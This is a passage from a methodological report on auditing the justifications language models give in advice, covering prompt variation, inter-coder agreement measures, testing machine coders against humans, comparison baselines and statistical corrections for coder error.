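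The pilot needs more than one sample because the auditor can't tell from a single reply whether an odd result is chance or the model's regular reaction to one wording of one question. More samples would reduce only the chance variation, although the formula treats the whole residual as chance. The auditor should also make sure that repeated samples are newly generated. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the AI judges look perfectly consistent.

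Testing every combination of six wordings, two orders of options, three system prompts and four languages would require 144 versions of each question, or 7,200 replies per model for 50 questions. Messing advises treating changes of answer format or reasoning mode as separate factors, since they may change what the test measures. To limit the number of replies, the main audit can vary wording and option order, while smaller experiments on some of the questions vary the other factors one at a time.

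### When there is no default to report

G measures how well an audit tells models apart, so a low G doesn't prove that models lack defaults. If five models all gave prudential reasons 60% of the time under every wording, the variance between models would be close to zero and so would G, even though each model had a very stable default. To find out whether one model has a default, the auditor has to compare how often that model gives each kind of reason under different wordings.

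Suppose one model mentions market worth in 28%, 31%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 29% of its replies under six wordings of a question, and another does so in 12%, 45%, 20%, 51%, 15% and 38%. Both average about 30%, but only the first model has a default worth reporting as a single number. A model can have a default without giving the same reasons every time. If it mentions market worth in about three replies out of ten however the user phrases the question, that mixture is its default.

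The second model's average depends on which wordings the auditor wrote. Adding more wordings would make the average more precise if the variation were random, but the variation may be systematic. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that describing a situation in the prompt systematically shifted the values models expressed. If the high shares all came from wordings with "offer" and the low ones from wordings with "move", the auditor should report a separate result for each word. If no such pattern appears, the auditor should conclude that the model has no default for that code on those questions.

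How much variation is too much depends on the claim. For each question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the spread of a model's answers over ten random repeats and over 30 versions of the prompt with the spread between different models. If rewording the prompt changes a model's answers more than models typically differ from each other, a ranking of models means little. A claim about one model's leading kind of reason instead requires checking that the same code ranks first under nearly every wording. The auditor should choose these thresholds before seeing the results.

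An audit deliberately selects open questions, on which several reasons are plausible, and this will probably make a model's reasons look less stable than they are in ordinary use. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, rewriting the posts changed 54% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other person, which suggests that the clearer cases were much more stable. A few questions with one obvious consideration are therefore worth including for comparison. If a model's reasons change with the wording of those questions too, the openness of the others can't be the whole explanation.

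## Measuring agreement between human and machine coders

Two models can appear to give different reasons because the coders were inconsistent. If one coder reads "that skill is going to waste behind a counter" as industrial and another reads it as a remark about the user's own career, the share of a model's justifications coded as industrial depends partly on who coded its replies. The auditor therefore has to measure how often coders working separately give the same text the same code.

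### Training the coders and testing them

Ylä-Anttila, Vesa and colleagues (2018), in *Up with ecology, down with economy?*, trained six coders for a study of climate coverage in the newspapers of five countries. For each of five meetings, every coder worked through a set of 10–15 articles. The coders compared their results, clarified the codebook where cases had been difficult, and used the revised version on the next set. They calculated agreement at the fifth meeting. All the practice articles were about a climate conference that the study left out, so none of them contributed to the results.

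An auditor can train coders in the same way on practice replies, then test them on replies that nobody has discussed. Each coder works alone, and the auditor saves the codes and calculates agreement for every category before the coders talk. If they agree too rarely on a category, the auditor revises its rule and runs another test on fresh replies, because the coders would remember how they had settled the old ones.

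Published agreement figures may be too high when coders have not worked independently. In *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*, Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018) argue that coders who talk during training, and sometimes during coding, adapt to one another without becoming more accurate. They also quote Krippendorff's observation that analysts typically repeat reliability tests until the coders pass. Auditors should report every attempt, since coders may eventually pass by luck.

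The coders shouldn't know which model or person wrote a reply. A coder who expects one company's model to stress productivity will probably find more industrial reasons in its advice. Removing names may not be enough, because models often use headings and bullet points, and people on forums make typos. The auditor can strip the formatting from every reply without changing its words, and afterwards ask the coders to guess who wrote each one. If they can tell people from models but not one model from another, the comparison between models is still blind, and only the comparison with human advice is in doubt.

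The test should include advice from every source, with a separate agreement figure for each. Forum advice may be more ironic than a model's and leave more unsaid. If coders agree well on the models' replies but poorly on people's, part of any difference between the two profiles may come from the coding.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Two coders who tossed coins would still agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions, so a raw percentage makes agreement look better than it is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

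α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the auditor observes and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if the codes had nothing to do with the text. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It falls below 0 if they disagree more than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders read 100 replies and mark whether each one contains an industrial reason. Both say yes to 20 replies, both say no to 60, and they differ on the other 20, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. The expected disagreement is the chance that two marks drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, differ. There are 60 yeses and 140 noes, so this chance is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or 0.422. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.422 = 0.53.

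The table compares this invented case with another in which the code is rare.

| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both coders say no | 60 | 92 |
| The coders differ | 20 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.422 | 0.095 |
| Alpha | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Yes marks that the other coder matched | 40 of 60 | 4 of 10 |

Reasons based on fame or inspiration will probably be rare in most advice. In the second case, the coders agree on 94 replies, but for 92 of those they agree that the code is absent. When one coder assigns the code, the other usually doesn't.

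Alpha is also unstable when coders use a code only a few times. If both coders had said yes to two of the replies on which they differed, alpha would have risen from 0.37 to 0.65 for the rare code but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for the common one. If one coder assigned a code to three replies and the other never used it, they would agree on 97% of replies, but alpha would be −0.01. Weber and colleagues list a study of children's television in which alpha was 1.00 for fairness and loyalty but 0 for authority and purity, because at least one coder had marked those two as absent everywhere. If neither coder ever uses a code, alpha can't be calculated because the expected disagreement is zero.

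A test of 100 replies is too small to measure agreement on rare codes. If 3% of replies cite fame as a reason, the auditor needs about 1,000 replies to find 30 that do. Adding replies to questions that invite this reason, such as whether a well-known conductor should give up an orchestra, takes less work. But alpha depends on how common a code is, so the alpha for these added replies doesn't apply to the main sample, and the auditor should report it separately.

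Krippendorff customarily requires an alpha of at least 0.8. He calls 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable (quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*). *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) mentions more lenient recommendations that permit 0.4 on a related measure. It also cites simulations by Stefan Geiß in which fairly weak agreement was sometimes enough in large samples, while small samples required high agreement to reveal subtle patterns.

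A reasonable rule for an audit is to compare models on a code if alpha reaches 0.8 and to call the comparison tentative if alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Below 0.667, the auditor can still publish the count but shouldn't rank models by it.

### Replies with several codes

Most replies contain several reasons, so coders must first agree where each reason begins and ends. Dividing the replies in advance would avoid this problem, but the test would then leave out one source of error. Ylä-Anttila and colleagues calculated separate figures for finding the claims in an article and for classifying them, and an audit should do the same. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for a version of alpha that measures agreement on how to divide continuous material.

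In the codebook proposed here, a passage has one code, or two if it is a compromise. The simplest way to measure agreement is to treat each category as a yes-or-no question and calculate a separate alpha for each, which shows the auditor which rules need work. *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016) develops a version of alpha that compares whole sets of codes, so a coder who chooses "domestic" partly agrees with one who chooses "domestic and industrial". The software described in *Package {mvalpha}* calculates this version and distinguishes a coder who decided that no code applied from one who never coded the passage. A high alpha for the whole codebook can hide a rare category on which the coders hardly ever agree.

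Allowing several codes per passage can make coding less reliable. Baden and colleagues cite a warning from Krippendorff and Craggs that people are much less reliable at recognising whether a category applies than at choosing between its values when it does. Baden and colleagues also point out that a list of codes doesn't record how the meanings interact. A passage coded as both "domestic" and "industrial" could be a compromise, or the coder could have divided the text wrongly, so coders should mark compromises explicitly and the auditor should test that mark separately.

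The choice of formula matters for the stance field too. Nominal alpha gives the same weight to confusing "endorses" with "mentions" as to confusing "endorses" with "rejects". Ordinal alpha gives less weight to the first mistake, which is appropriate if "mentions" lies between the other two. In Krippendorff's example with four coders, the same data give a nominal alpha of 0.743 and an ordinal alpha of 0.815. An auditor could therefore turn a failing result into a passing one by choosing the formula after seeing the results.

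### Agreement in comparable studies

Ylä-Anttila and colleagues report agreement of 0.92 for finding claims in climate coverage and 0.95 for classifying the type of evaluation. They don't name the coefficient or give a figure for each order of worth. They used four broad types: ecological, economic, a combination of the two, and other. Distinguishing an argument about melting peatlands from one about lost jobs is much easier than deciding whether "you will earn more" appeals to market worth, so an auditor can't expect agreement of 0.95 with the strict rule.

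In *Actors and justifications in media debates on Arctic climate change*, Kukkonen, Stoddart and Ylä-Anttila (2021) give no agreement figure for their coding of 745 statements from Finnish and Canadian newspapers. The omission matters because their main finding depends on a category they had to construct. They found that the most central type of justification in both countries was "eco-industrial", which they define as supporting environmental concern with scientific knowledge. One example is a meteorological institute's statement that Arctic snow and ice cover had shrunk. Another coder could reasonably have read this as a fact that supports no particular demand.

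Coders agree much less on moral foundations. In four studies, Weber and colleagues asked people to name the most important of six foundations in political news articles, or to say that an article had no moral content. Alpha between pairs of coders averaged 0.14 in the most trained groups, who had taken a seminar on the theory, and 0.11 among students with an hour of online training. When a match on either the first or the second choice counted as agreement, the averages rose to 0.18 and 0.17. Earlier studies of moral foundations had mostly reported values between 0.67 and 1.00.

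Some of the disagreement was over rare categories. One well-trained pair used "sanctity" seven times between them, but never for the same article. Weber and colleagues had more success when they assigned coders one foundation at a time and asked them to highlight relevant words. Highlights for the same foundation resembled each other more often than they would have if coders had highlighted at random, according to a simulation. Still, among the first group of students to try this, the assigned foundation was the best match for only 23–35% of highlights, compared with a naive baseline of 20%.

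News articles are particularly difficult to code, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge, because journalists try not to moralise. Advice is easier to code because each passage is short and its argument is explicit.

*Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021) is probably the closest comparison. Two trained students classified statements on a debating website by whether they justified a claim with a goal or norm, a consequence, a property of the thing in question, or something else. Their agreement on the 100 arguments set aside for the test was 0.53 (alpha). The same procedure gave 0.81 for the easier question of whether a claim advocated or opposed something.

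Jo and colleagues trace the lower figure to two main problems. The line between a consequence and a property was unclear in statements such as "an asset tax is the most fair system of taxing citizens". Some statements also contained several justifications, and the students had to pick the most important one. They sometimes picked different ones but usually classified their own choice correctly. Dividing replies into passages should prevent much of the second problem.

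The unclear boundary mattered little in that study because Jo and colleagues later treated consequences and properties alike. The disagreement about the wasted skill similarly doesn't matter under an audit's loose rule. The auditor should therefore calculate alpha separately for the strict and loose counts, and may find that only the loose count is reliable enough for comparing models.

### Testing a machine coder

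An audit with thousands of replies per model is too large for people to code in full. A language model could do most of the coding if it applied the coding rules about as well as a person. Liu's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, shows how to test this and how easily a reassuring result can mislead.

Liu and a second trained coder scored 200 speeches from the UK House of Commons on how fully speakers justified their positions, how much respect they showed for social groups, and how they dealt with counterarguments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 then scored the same speeches using the same written rules. Each model scored every speech five times on each measure. Liu took the median of each model's five scores, then used the median of those four medians.

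The test compared the ensemble's agreement with Liu to the second coder's agreement with Liu. The ensemble passed if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference lay between -0.10 and 0.10. Liu set a limit in both directions because unusually high agreement can also indicate a problem, such as the models using only a few safe scores.

| | Two humans: AC1 | Two humans: kappa | Ensemble and Liu: AC1 | Ensemble and Liu: kappa | Difference in AC1 (95% interval) |
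|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.10 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.23 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) |

The ensemble passed on all three measures. It also passed on counterarguments, where the two human coders agreed poorly. Liu gave the top score to 48% of speeches and the second coder gave it to 1%, because they had understood the rule differently. Matching the agreement between two people is a useful standard only if those people agree well, so Liu recommends against using the ensemble alone for counterarguments.

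The two coefficients also give very different results when one answer dominates. Kappa, like alpha, falls sharply, while AC1 deducts much less for chance. About 90% of speeches had the middle score for respect. Liu had planned to use kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 when the scores turned out to be lopsided. Many statisticians would defend the switch, but AC1 can be high even when a coder never finds a rare category. For the invented rare code above, AC1 would be 0.93, compared with an alpha of 0.37. If a person found fame in 3 of 100 replies and a machine found it in none, AC1 would be 0.97. On respect for groups, a program that gave every speech the middle score might well have passed Liu's test.

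An equivalence test is still a good idea for an audit because it directly checks whether a machine could replace a second coder. The auditor should run it on alpha as well as AC1, and report how many of the human coders' yes marks the machine matched.

Liu also found that the result didn't depend on any one model. All 24 estimated differences stayed within the band when Liu left out each model in turn or combined the scores differently. Agreement was no lower on speeches from 2025, which were probably too recent to be in much of the models' training data. One weakness is that Liu was both a coder and the author of the rules, and authors may rely on ideas they never wrote down. The ensemble agreed more closely with the second coder, who had only the written rules, as the models did.

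### Writing the machine coder's instructions

Small changes to a machine coder's prompt can alter its codes. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills by policy topic and decide whether survey answers were emotional. They varied whether the prompt included category descriptions, notes on difficult cases, and examples. Adding a little of this information to a bare prompt produced the largest improvement. Adding more usually helped only slightly and sometimes reduced accuracy.

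The codebook for bills places abortion under civil rights, but without the note about abortion, the models often filed it under health. A machine coder in an audit may similarly label any sentence about family "domestic", so the prompt should include the codebook's exclusions as well as its definitions.

Another note, used in the emotion task, encouraged the models to match the researchers' expectations of how common each category was. This might improve accuracy, but it would be unsuitable for an audit, because telling a machine coder how many market reasons to expect would bias the count toward the auditor's expectations.

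Gunes and colleagues also found that identical requests could return different answers even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Auditors should therefore save every answer, along with the exact model version and prompt. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the two older ones in this study, but the effect of each prompt varied so much with the task and model that every audit needs its own test. The auditor should develop the prompt on practice replies and finalize it before that test, as with the codebook.

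A model may code better when asked about all the categories together than when asked about one at a time. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *MoVa*, using Reddit comments that people had already coded for moral foundations. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a coder finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini, asking about all five foundations at once raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Even the higher scores are low, and both categories, like an audit's rarer codes, are hard to recognise.

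The improvement probably came from relationships between the categories, since telling the model which other foundations were present helped about as much. This could distort counts of compromises, because a model trained on texts where family duty and care usually appear together may add one whenever the other is present. Definitions brought no significant further improvement in that study, perhaps because the models' training had already covered the moral foundations well. It is less likely to have covered an audit's own distinction between market and prudential reasons.

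### When machines agree on the wrong code

Using several machine coders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three coders each get 20% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

High agreement between machines doesn't rule out shared errors. Three machines might code 500 passages, of which 100 mention a duty to parents. In 20 of those 100, the advice is to disregard the duty, as in "don't let guilt about the family hold you back". If all three machines code by topic alone and mark those 100 passages, and no others, as endorsing the domestic order, alpha is 1 even though a fifth of the marked passages are coded wrongly.

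Baden and colleagues note that in crowd coding, each person's biases may add only a little to the total error, whereas misclassification by machines "is never unstructured". A machine's mistakes tend to follow a pattern, and models trained on much of the same text could easily share that pattern. Liu interprets agreement within the ensemble as convergence among "four independent providers", but two of the four models are from Anthropic, and even using four separate companies wouldn't guarantee independent errors.

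Repeating a request to one model offers even less protection against error, because the model can make the same mistake each time. Liu's models gave the same score all five times for 69–85% of speeches, depending on the measure, which shows only that they were fairly consistent.

Another risk arises when a model codes text by a model from the same family. The coder may recognise that family's typical phrases more easily, or it may treat them as too ordinary to count as reasons. For example, if one company's models regularly write "do what is right for you", another model from that company might pass over a remark about autonomy that a different coder would record. Liu's results can't show whether this happens, because people gave all the speeches.

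The choice of machine coder could reverse an audit's conclusion if coders detect reasons better in replies from their own model family. Suppose models A and B both give industrial reasons in 20% of passages. Coder X, from A's family, finds 90% of these passages in A's replies and 70% in B's. Coder Y, from B's family, finds 70% in A's and 90% in B's. If neither coder produces false positives, X will code 18% of A's passages and 14% of B's as industrial, while Y will code 14% of A's and 18% of B's that way.

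| | Industrial share for model A | Industrial share for model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| According to coder X | 18% | 14% |
| According to coder Y | 14% | 18% |

An auditor using only coder X would report that model A is the more industrial, while one using only coder Y would report that model B is. A single accuracy figure would not show this disagreement, because both coders find 80% of the industrial reasons when each model supplies the same number of passages.

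To detect this, people have to code a random sample from every source, and the auditor has to compare each machine's codes with theirs separately for each source. The auditor can also use the human codes to correct a profile for the machine's errors. At least one machine coder should come from a company whose models aren't in the audit. If the machines lead to different conclusions, the auditor should publish each result, because selecting one afterwards would let the auditor decide the finding.

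When a machine and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. A third coder can review a sample of these cases without knowing which code came from the machine. The auditor should also include cases where the two agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Baden and colleagues argue that some disagreement between coders, which they call *valid disagreement*, accurately reflects the text rather than coding error. Forcing coders to agree, they argue, can make the results more reliable but less valid. They describe three ways valid disagreement can arise.

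- **Ambiguity:** The text gives too little information. One of their examples is a columnist's tweet, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?", which may or may not be a prediction. The sentence about a skill going to waste behind a counter is similar, because it leaves open whether the loss is only the user's.
- **Polysemy:** The text has several meanings at once, like the campaign slogan "It's the economy, stupid", which is about both economics and politics. "Bread is in your blood" could appeal to family tradition and a personal calling together.
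- **Interchangeability:** The codebook offers two correct ways to record one meaning. A politician's tweet that Trump "will likely not win" predicts either a likely defeat or an unlikely victory. If a model writes "Your parents wouldn't mind if you left", one coder may record that it rejects a family duty to stay, and another that it endorses the parents' wishes as a reason to go.

A formal rule can settle the third kind of case, but Baden and colleagues warn that such rules make the code depend on trivial differences in phrasing. This is a particular risk when an audit tests paraphrases. A model might write "your parents wouldn't mind" in one reply and "you don't owe it to your parents to stay" in another to express the same thought. If the rule coded the two replies differently, the model's reasons would look less stable than they were.

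Valid disagreement recurs on the same texts whoever the coders are, while a biased coder differs from the others on many texts. Two coders are too few to show which is happening. Baden and colleagues suggest having two people code every text and a larger group code some of them. In an audit, ten people in two separate groups could code 50 passages. If both groups split almost evenly on the sentence about the wasted skill, the sentence or the coding rule is probably the cause. If one person codes every mention of pay as "market" and the other nine don't, that person needs more training.

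Recurring disagreement can still come from an unclear codebook. Liu's two coders disagreed about counterarguments because the rule didn't say whether a speaker had to name the opposing view, and the four models also disagreed with one another on the same speeches. Liu concludes that the rule needs revising. The auditor should try a clearer rule first, but keep the disagreement if coders could agree only by ignoring something in the text.

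Weber and colleagues also regard low agreement as partly informative, because varied vocabulary in the articles and differences in coders' political views predicted it. But all their predictors together explained only 5.6% of the variation in agreement between pairs of coders, so most of that variation could still be noise.

Baden and colleagues propose subtracting valid disagreement before calculating reliability, so that good studies of ambiguous material can meet the usual thresholds. This is fair in principle, but it gives researchers an incentive to classify coding errors as valid disagreement. An auditor who reports an adjusted alpha should also report the unadjusted one, with examples of the passages that account for the difference.

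The dataset should include every coder's original code, even if the coders later agree on a final one. If six of ten coders call a passage industrial and four call it prudential, the passage can then count as 0.6 of an industrial reason and 0.4 of a prudential one.

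## Calculating a model's profile and deciding whether it is skewed

Once the coders have finished, auditors calculate a model's profile by counting the reasons in each category and dividing by a total. More than one total is defensible, and the choice can change which kind of reason ranks first.

### Claims, codes and replies

Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio report what share of the claims in Finnish press coverage of globalization between 1999 and 2005 used each order of worth. The last column of the table shows their figures converted into shares of all the codes.

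| Justification | Share of claims | Share of codes |
|---|---|---|
| Civic | 82% | 48% |
| Market | 55% | 32% |
| Industrial | 18% | 11% |
| Ecological | 10% | 6% |
| Fame | 3% | 2% |
| Domestic | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 170% | 100% |

The shares of claims add up to 170% because many claims had more than one justification. Civic reasons appeared in 82% of claims but made up 48% of the codes. Someone who read "82% civic" as a share of the whole debate would think market reasons were almost absent, when they appeared in more than half of claims.

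The total number of claims is easy to confuse with the total number of codes. The published table of shares has a total of 1,217 under a heading about claims, but a note to the same article gives 717 claims. At 1.7 codes each, 717 claims would have about 1,219 codes, so 1,217 is probably the number of codes. An auditor should print both totals and label them.

Long replies can also make a model look skewed when its mix of reasons is the same as people's. Suppose people give two reasons per reply and a model gives six, and 20% of the reasons are industrial in both cases. If the reasons are independent of one another, 36% of the human replies will contain at least one industrial reason, compared with 74% of the model's. The model looks twice as industrial by share of replies, so comparisons with people should use shares of reasons. The share of replies is still worth publishing because it is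 the chance that a user will come across a given order in a single answer.

Calculating the profile as shares of all reasons gives long replies more weight. If one reply gives a single domestic reason and another gives one domestic and three prudential reasons, 60% of the reasons are prudential. If each reply instead has equal weight, split evenly among its reasons, 62.5% of the total weight is domestic. When the two methods disagree, a few long replies are probably responsible, and the auditor should report both results.

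### Breadth within a reply and across replies

Counting how many orders a model uses would treat an order that appears once like one that appears a thousand times. Entropy takes the shares into account. If pᵢ is the share of order i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if every reason belongs to one order and highest if all the orders are equally common. Most readers find its units hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into an *effective number*, exp(H), which is the number of equally common orders that would have the same entropy. For the globalization debate, H is 1.24 and the effective number is about 3.5, although six orders appeared.

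The effective number can't replace the shares, because very different profiles can have the same one. It also doesn't show where the variety comes from. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models and had another model label what each response compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors, and five models wrote most of those. Among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was only 1.86, and 85% compared time to a river. Models that give advice also often list alternatives, so an auditor who pooled all their reasons could easily overestimate the models' range.

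The three invented models in this table all give market, industrial, domestic and civic reasons equally often overall. The values are effective numbers of orders.

| What the model does | Within one reply | Across replies to one question | Across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all four orders every time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses one order for each topic | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Picks one order at random each time | 1 | 4 | 4 |

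Their profiles are identical, but their users would read different things. Someone who asks the model that lists everything about the bakery will read four kinds of reason. With the model that uses one order for each topic, everybody who asks about a family business will read the same kind, perhaps domestic. With the model that picks at random, two siblings who ask the same question may get different arguments. The auditor should therefore report breadth at all three levels. For the reply and question levels, this means averaging the entropies of the individual replies or questions and then converting the average.

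A small sample can miss orders that a model rarely uses. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the effective number to the claims models make about a topic, where a sample large enough for a repetitive model may be too small for a varied one. It therefore estimates how much of each model's range the sample covers, then reduces the samples until their coverage is equal. This problem hardly matters for an overall profile with a dozen codes and more than a thousand reasons. It matters more for short replies, since a reply with two reasons can't have an effective number above 2.

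### What to compare a profile with

A narrow profile is skewed only relative to a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar point about a 2025 paper in which Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". Jiang and colleagues treated two responses as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8, and used responses to unrelated prompts, which are hardly similar, as a comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20–32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. But without human responses to the same prompts, nobody could tell how unusual that convergence was.

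An audit of reasons needs human advice for comparison, but no human profile is neutral. Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio studied local disputes by coding 140 claims from Helsinki and 127 from Lyon that newspapers reported in the first half of 2005. In Helsinki, a quarter of the citizens' justifications and almost half of the city representatives' were industrial. In Lyon, more than a third of the citizens' justifications and nearly half of the representatives' were civic. Finnish parents fought the closure of a primary school by disputing the city's demographic statistics, while French residents opposed parking meters because the plan treated districts unequally. The same model could therefore look skewed when compared with one city but not the other.

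The contrast may not be purely national, because the cities argued about different things. Helsinki's main issue was school cuts, while Lyon's disputes ranged from parking to neighbourhood councils and the schooling of undocumented immigrants' children. The topic seems to matter within Finland too, since industrial reasons made up only about 11% of the codes in the globalization debate. A comparison set therefore has to consist of advice on the same questions the model answered.

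Equal shares for every order would be the easiest standard to apply because it needs no human data, but it has few other advantages. Boltanski and Thévenot assume that no order outranks the others, but this assumption is about legitimacy and doesn't imply that people should use the orders equally often. The standard also depends on how many orders are listed. With eight orders, the target for each is 12.5% of the reasons, and adding a ninth would lower it to 11.1%.

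*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses forum advice, which is free text about real problems, as its comparison set. However, forum users choose which posts to answer, and each forum has its own customs. On a forum where commenters must decide who was in the wrong, they will probably write more about fairness than a friend would.

Professional advisers are a better comparison if the auditor wants to know whether a model could replace one. But a careers counsellor, an accountant and a priest would give the 34-year-old in the bakery different reasons, so the auditor has to choose a profession and justify the choice. Professional norms may also discourage advisers from giving some reasons, such as what a client owes their parents.

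A national sample whose members write advice on the audit's questions is the only comparison set that can support a claim that a model argues differently from a country's people. Collecting one would be expensive, and many respondents would write a line or two about problems they had never faced.

Comparing a model's reasons with the user's own values serves a different purpose. Someone who cares most about family may reasonably want to know whether the advice reflects that. But an audit of defaults leaves users' values out of its prompts, so the model can't match its reasons to them. A perfect match might not be desirable anyway, since people often ask for advice to hear reasons they hadn't considered.

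For most audits, the best affordable comparison is probably forum advice plus a smaller sample of advice that the auditor pays people to write on the same questions. If the model looks skewed compared with only one of these sets, the auditor should report that. The auditor should choose the comparison sets before seeing the model's profile and name them in every claim. The comparison can show that a model is "more industrial than forum advice on these 50 questions", but calling the model "too industrial" also requires an argument about what advice should be like.

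### Correcting for coder error

A machine coder's mistakes can create a gap between two profiles or hide one. The coder's *sensitivity* to industrial reasons is the share of truly industrial passages that it marks as industrial. Its *specificity* is the share of all other passages that it correctly leaves unmarked. The auditor estimates both from passages that people have also coded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

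true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A hypothetical coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 marks 40% of a model's passages and 20% of the human advisers' passages as industrial. The corrected shares are (0.40 − 0.15)/0.65, or 38%, for the model and (0.20 − 0.15)/0.65, or 8%, for the humans. The human share falls so far because most of the human passages aren't industrial, which gives the coder more chances to mark one by mistake. About 14 of every 20 human passages that the coder marks are mistakes. The correction widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 31.

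This calculation assumes that the coder is equally accurate on both kinds of text. Its specificity on the model's text might be only 0.75, perhaps because the model writes about everything in terms of plans and goals. The model's share would then be (0.40 − 0.25)/0.55, or 27%, and the gap would shrink to 20 points.

Such differences in accuracy reversed a comparison between two models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), where machine judges marked the models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put Gemma 33 points behind. This is why the separate human check for each source matters, even though it requires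 much more coding by people.

Rare orders are especially hard to measure this way. With a specificity of 0.97, a coder would mark about 3% of passages as fame even if none of them appealed to it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction and sets the result to zero whenever the observed share is below the false-alarm rate. An auditor would do better to rely on human coding for an order this rare.

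The formula also treats each code as a separate yes-or-no question, so the corrected shares may not add up to 100%. A fuller version uses a table of how often the coder mislabels each code as each of the others, but it requires many human-coded examples of every code.

Correcting a share makes it less precise. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

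Here p is the observed share among n machine-coded passages, θ is the corrected share, s₁ is sensitivity and s₀ is specificity. People have coded m₁ passages that are truly industrial and m₀ that are not. If m₁ and m₀ are both 100 and the machine has coded 1,200 passages from each source, the human advisers' 8% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the 200 human-coded passages, so coding more passages by machine would barely reduce the margin of error.

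### Uncertainty when reasons share a question

An audit with 50 questions, six wordings of each and four reasons per reply produces 1,200 reasons, 24 for each question. These 24 are likely to resemble one another, so they contain less information than 24 reasons from different questions would. If each question has m reasons and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of a share grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.6, and the 1,200 reasons give the same precision as about 214 independent ones. For an observed share of 40%, the margin of error rises from 2.8 points to 6.6.

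Real benchmarks show effects of a similar size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error is 0.44 when the calculation ignores the grouping of questions by passage and 1.34 when it accounts for it.

The auditor can obtain a suitable interval by resampling whole questions. In each round, the auditor draws 50 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings, replies and reasons for each, and recalculates the gap between the model and the comparison set. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a version that also draws new values of sensitivity and specificity in each round, so that the interval includes uncertainty about the coder's accuracy.

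Each question in the sample should come with both its model replies and its human replies. Some questions lead both models and people to give industrial reasons, and comparing their replies question by question removes this shared variation. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they usually give narrower intervals without requiring more data.

Resampling questions doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of machine coder. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, Messing found that conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included such choices. In the safety application, overall differences between three machine judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Adding questions would not remove the overall differences, so the auditor should repeat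 the calculation with several machine coders.

### Combining machine codes with a human sample

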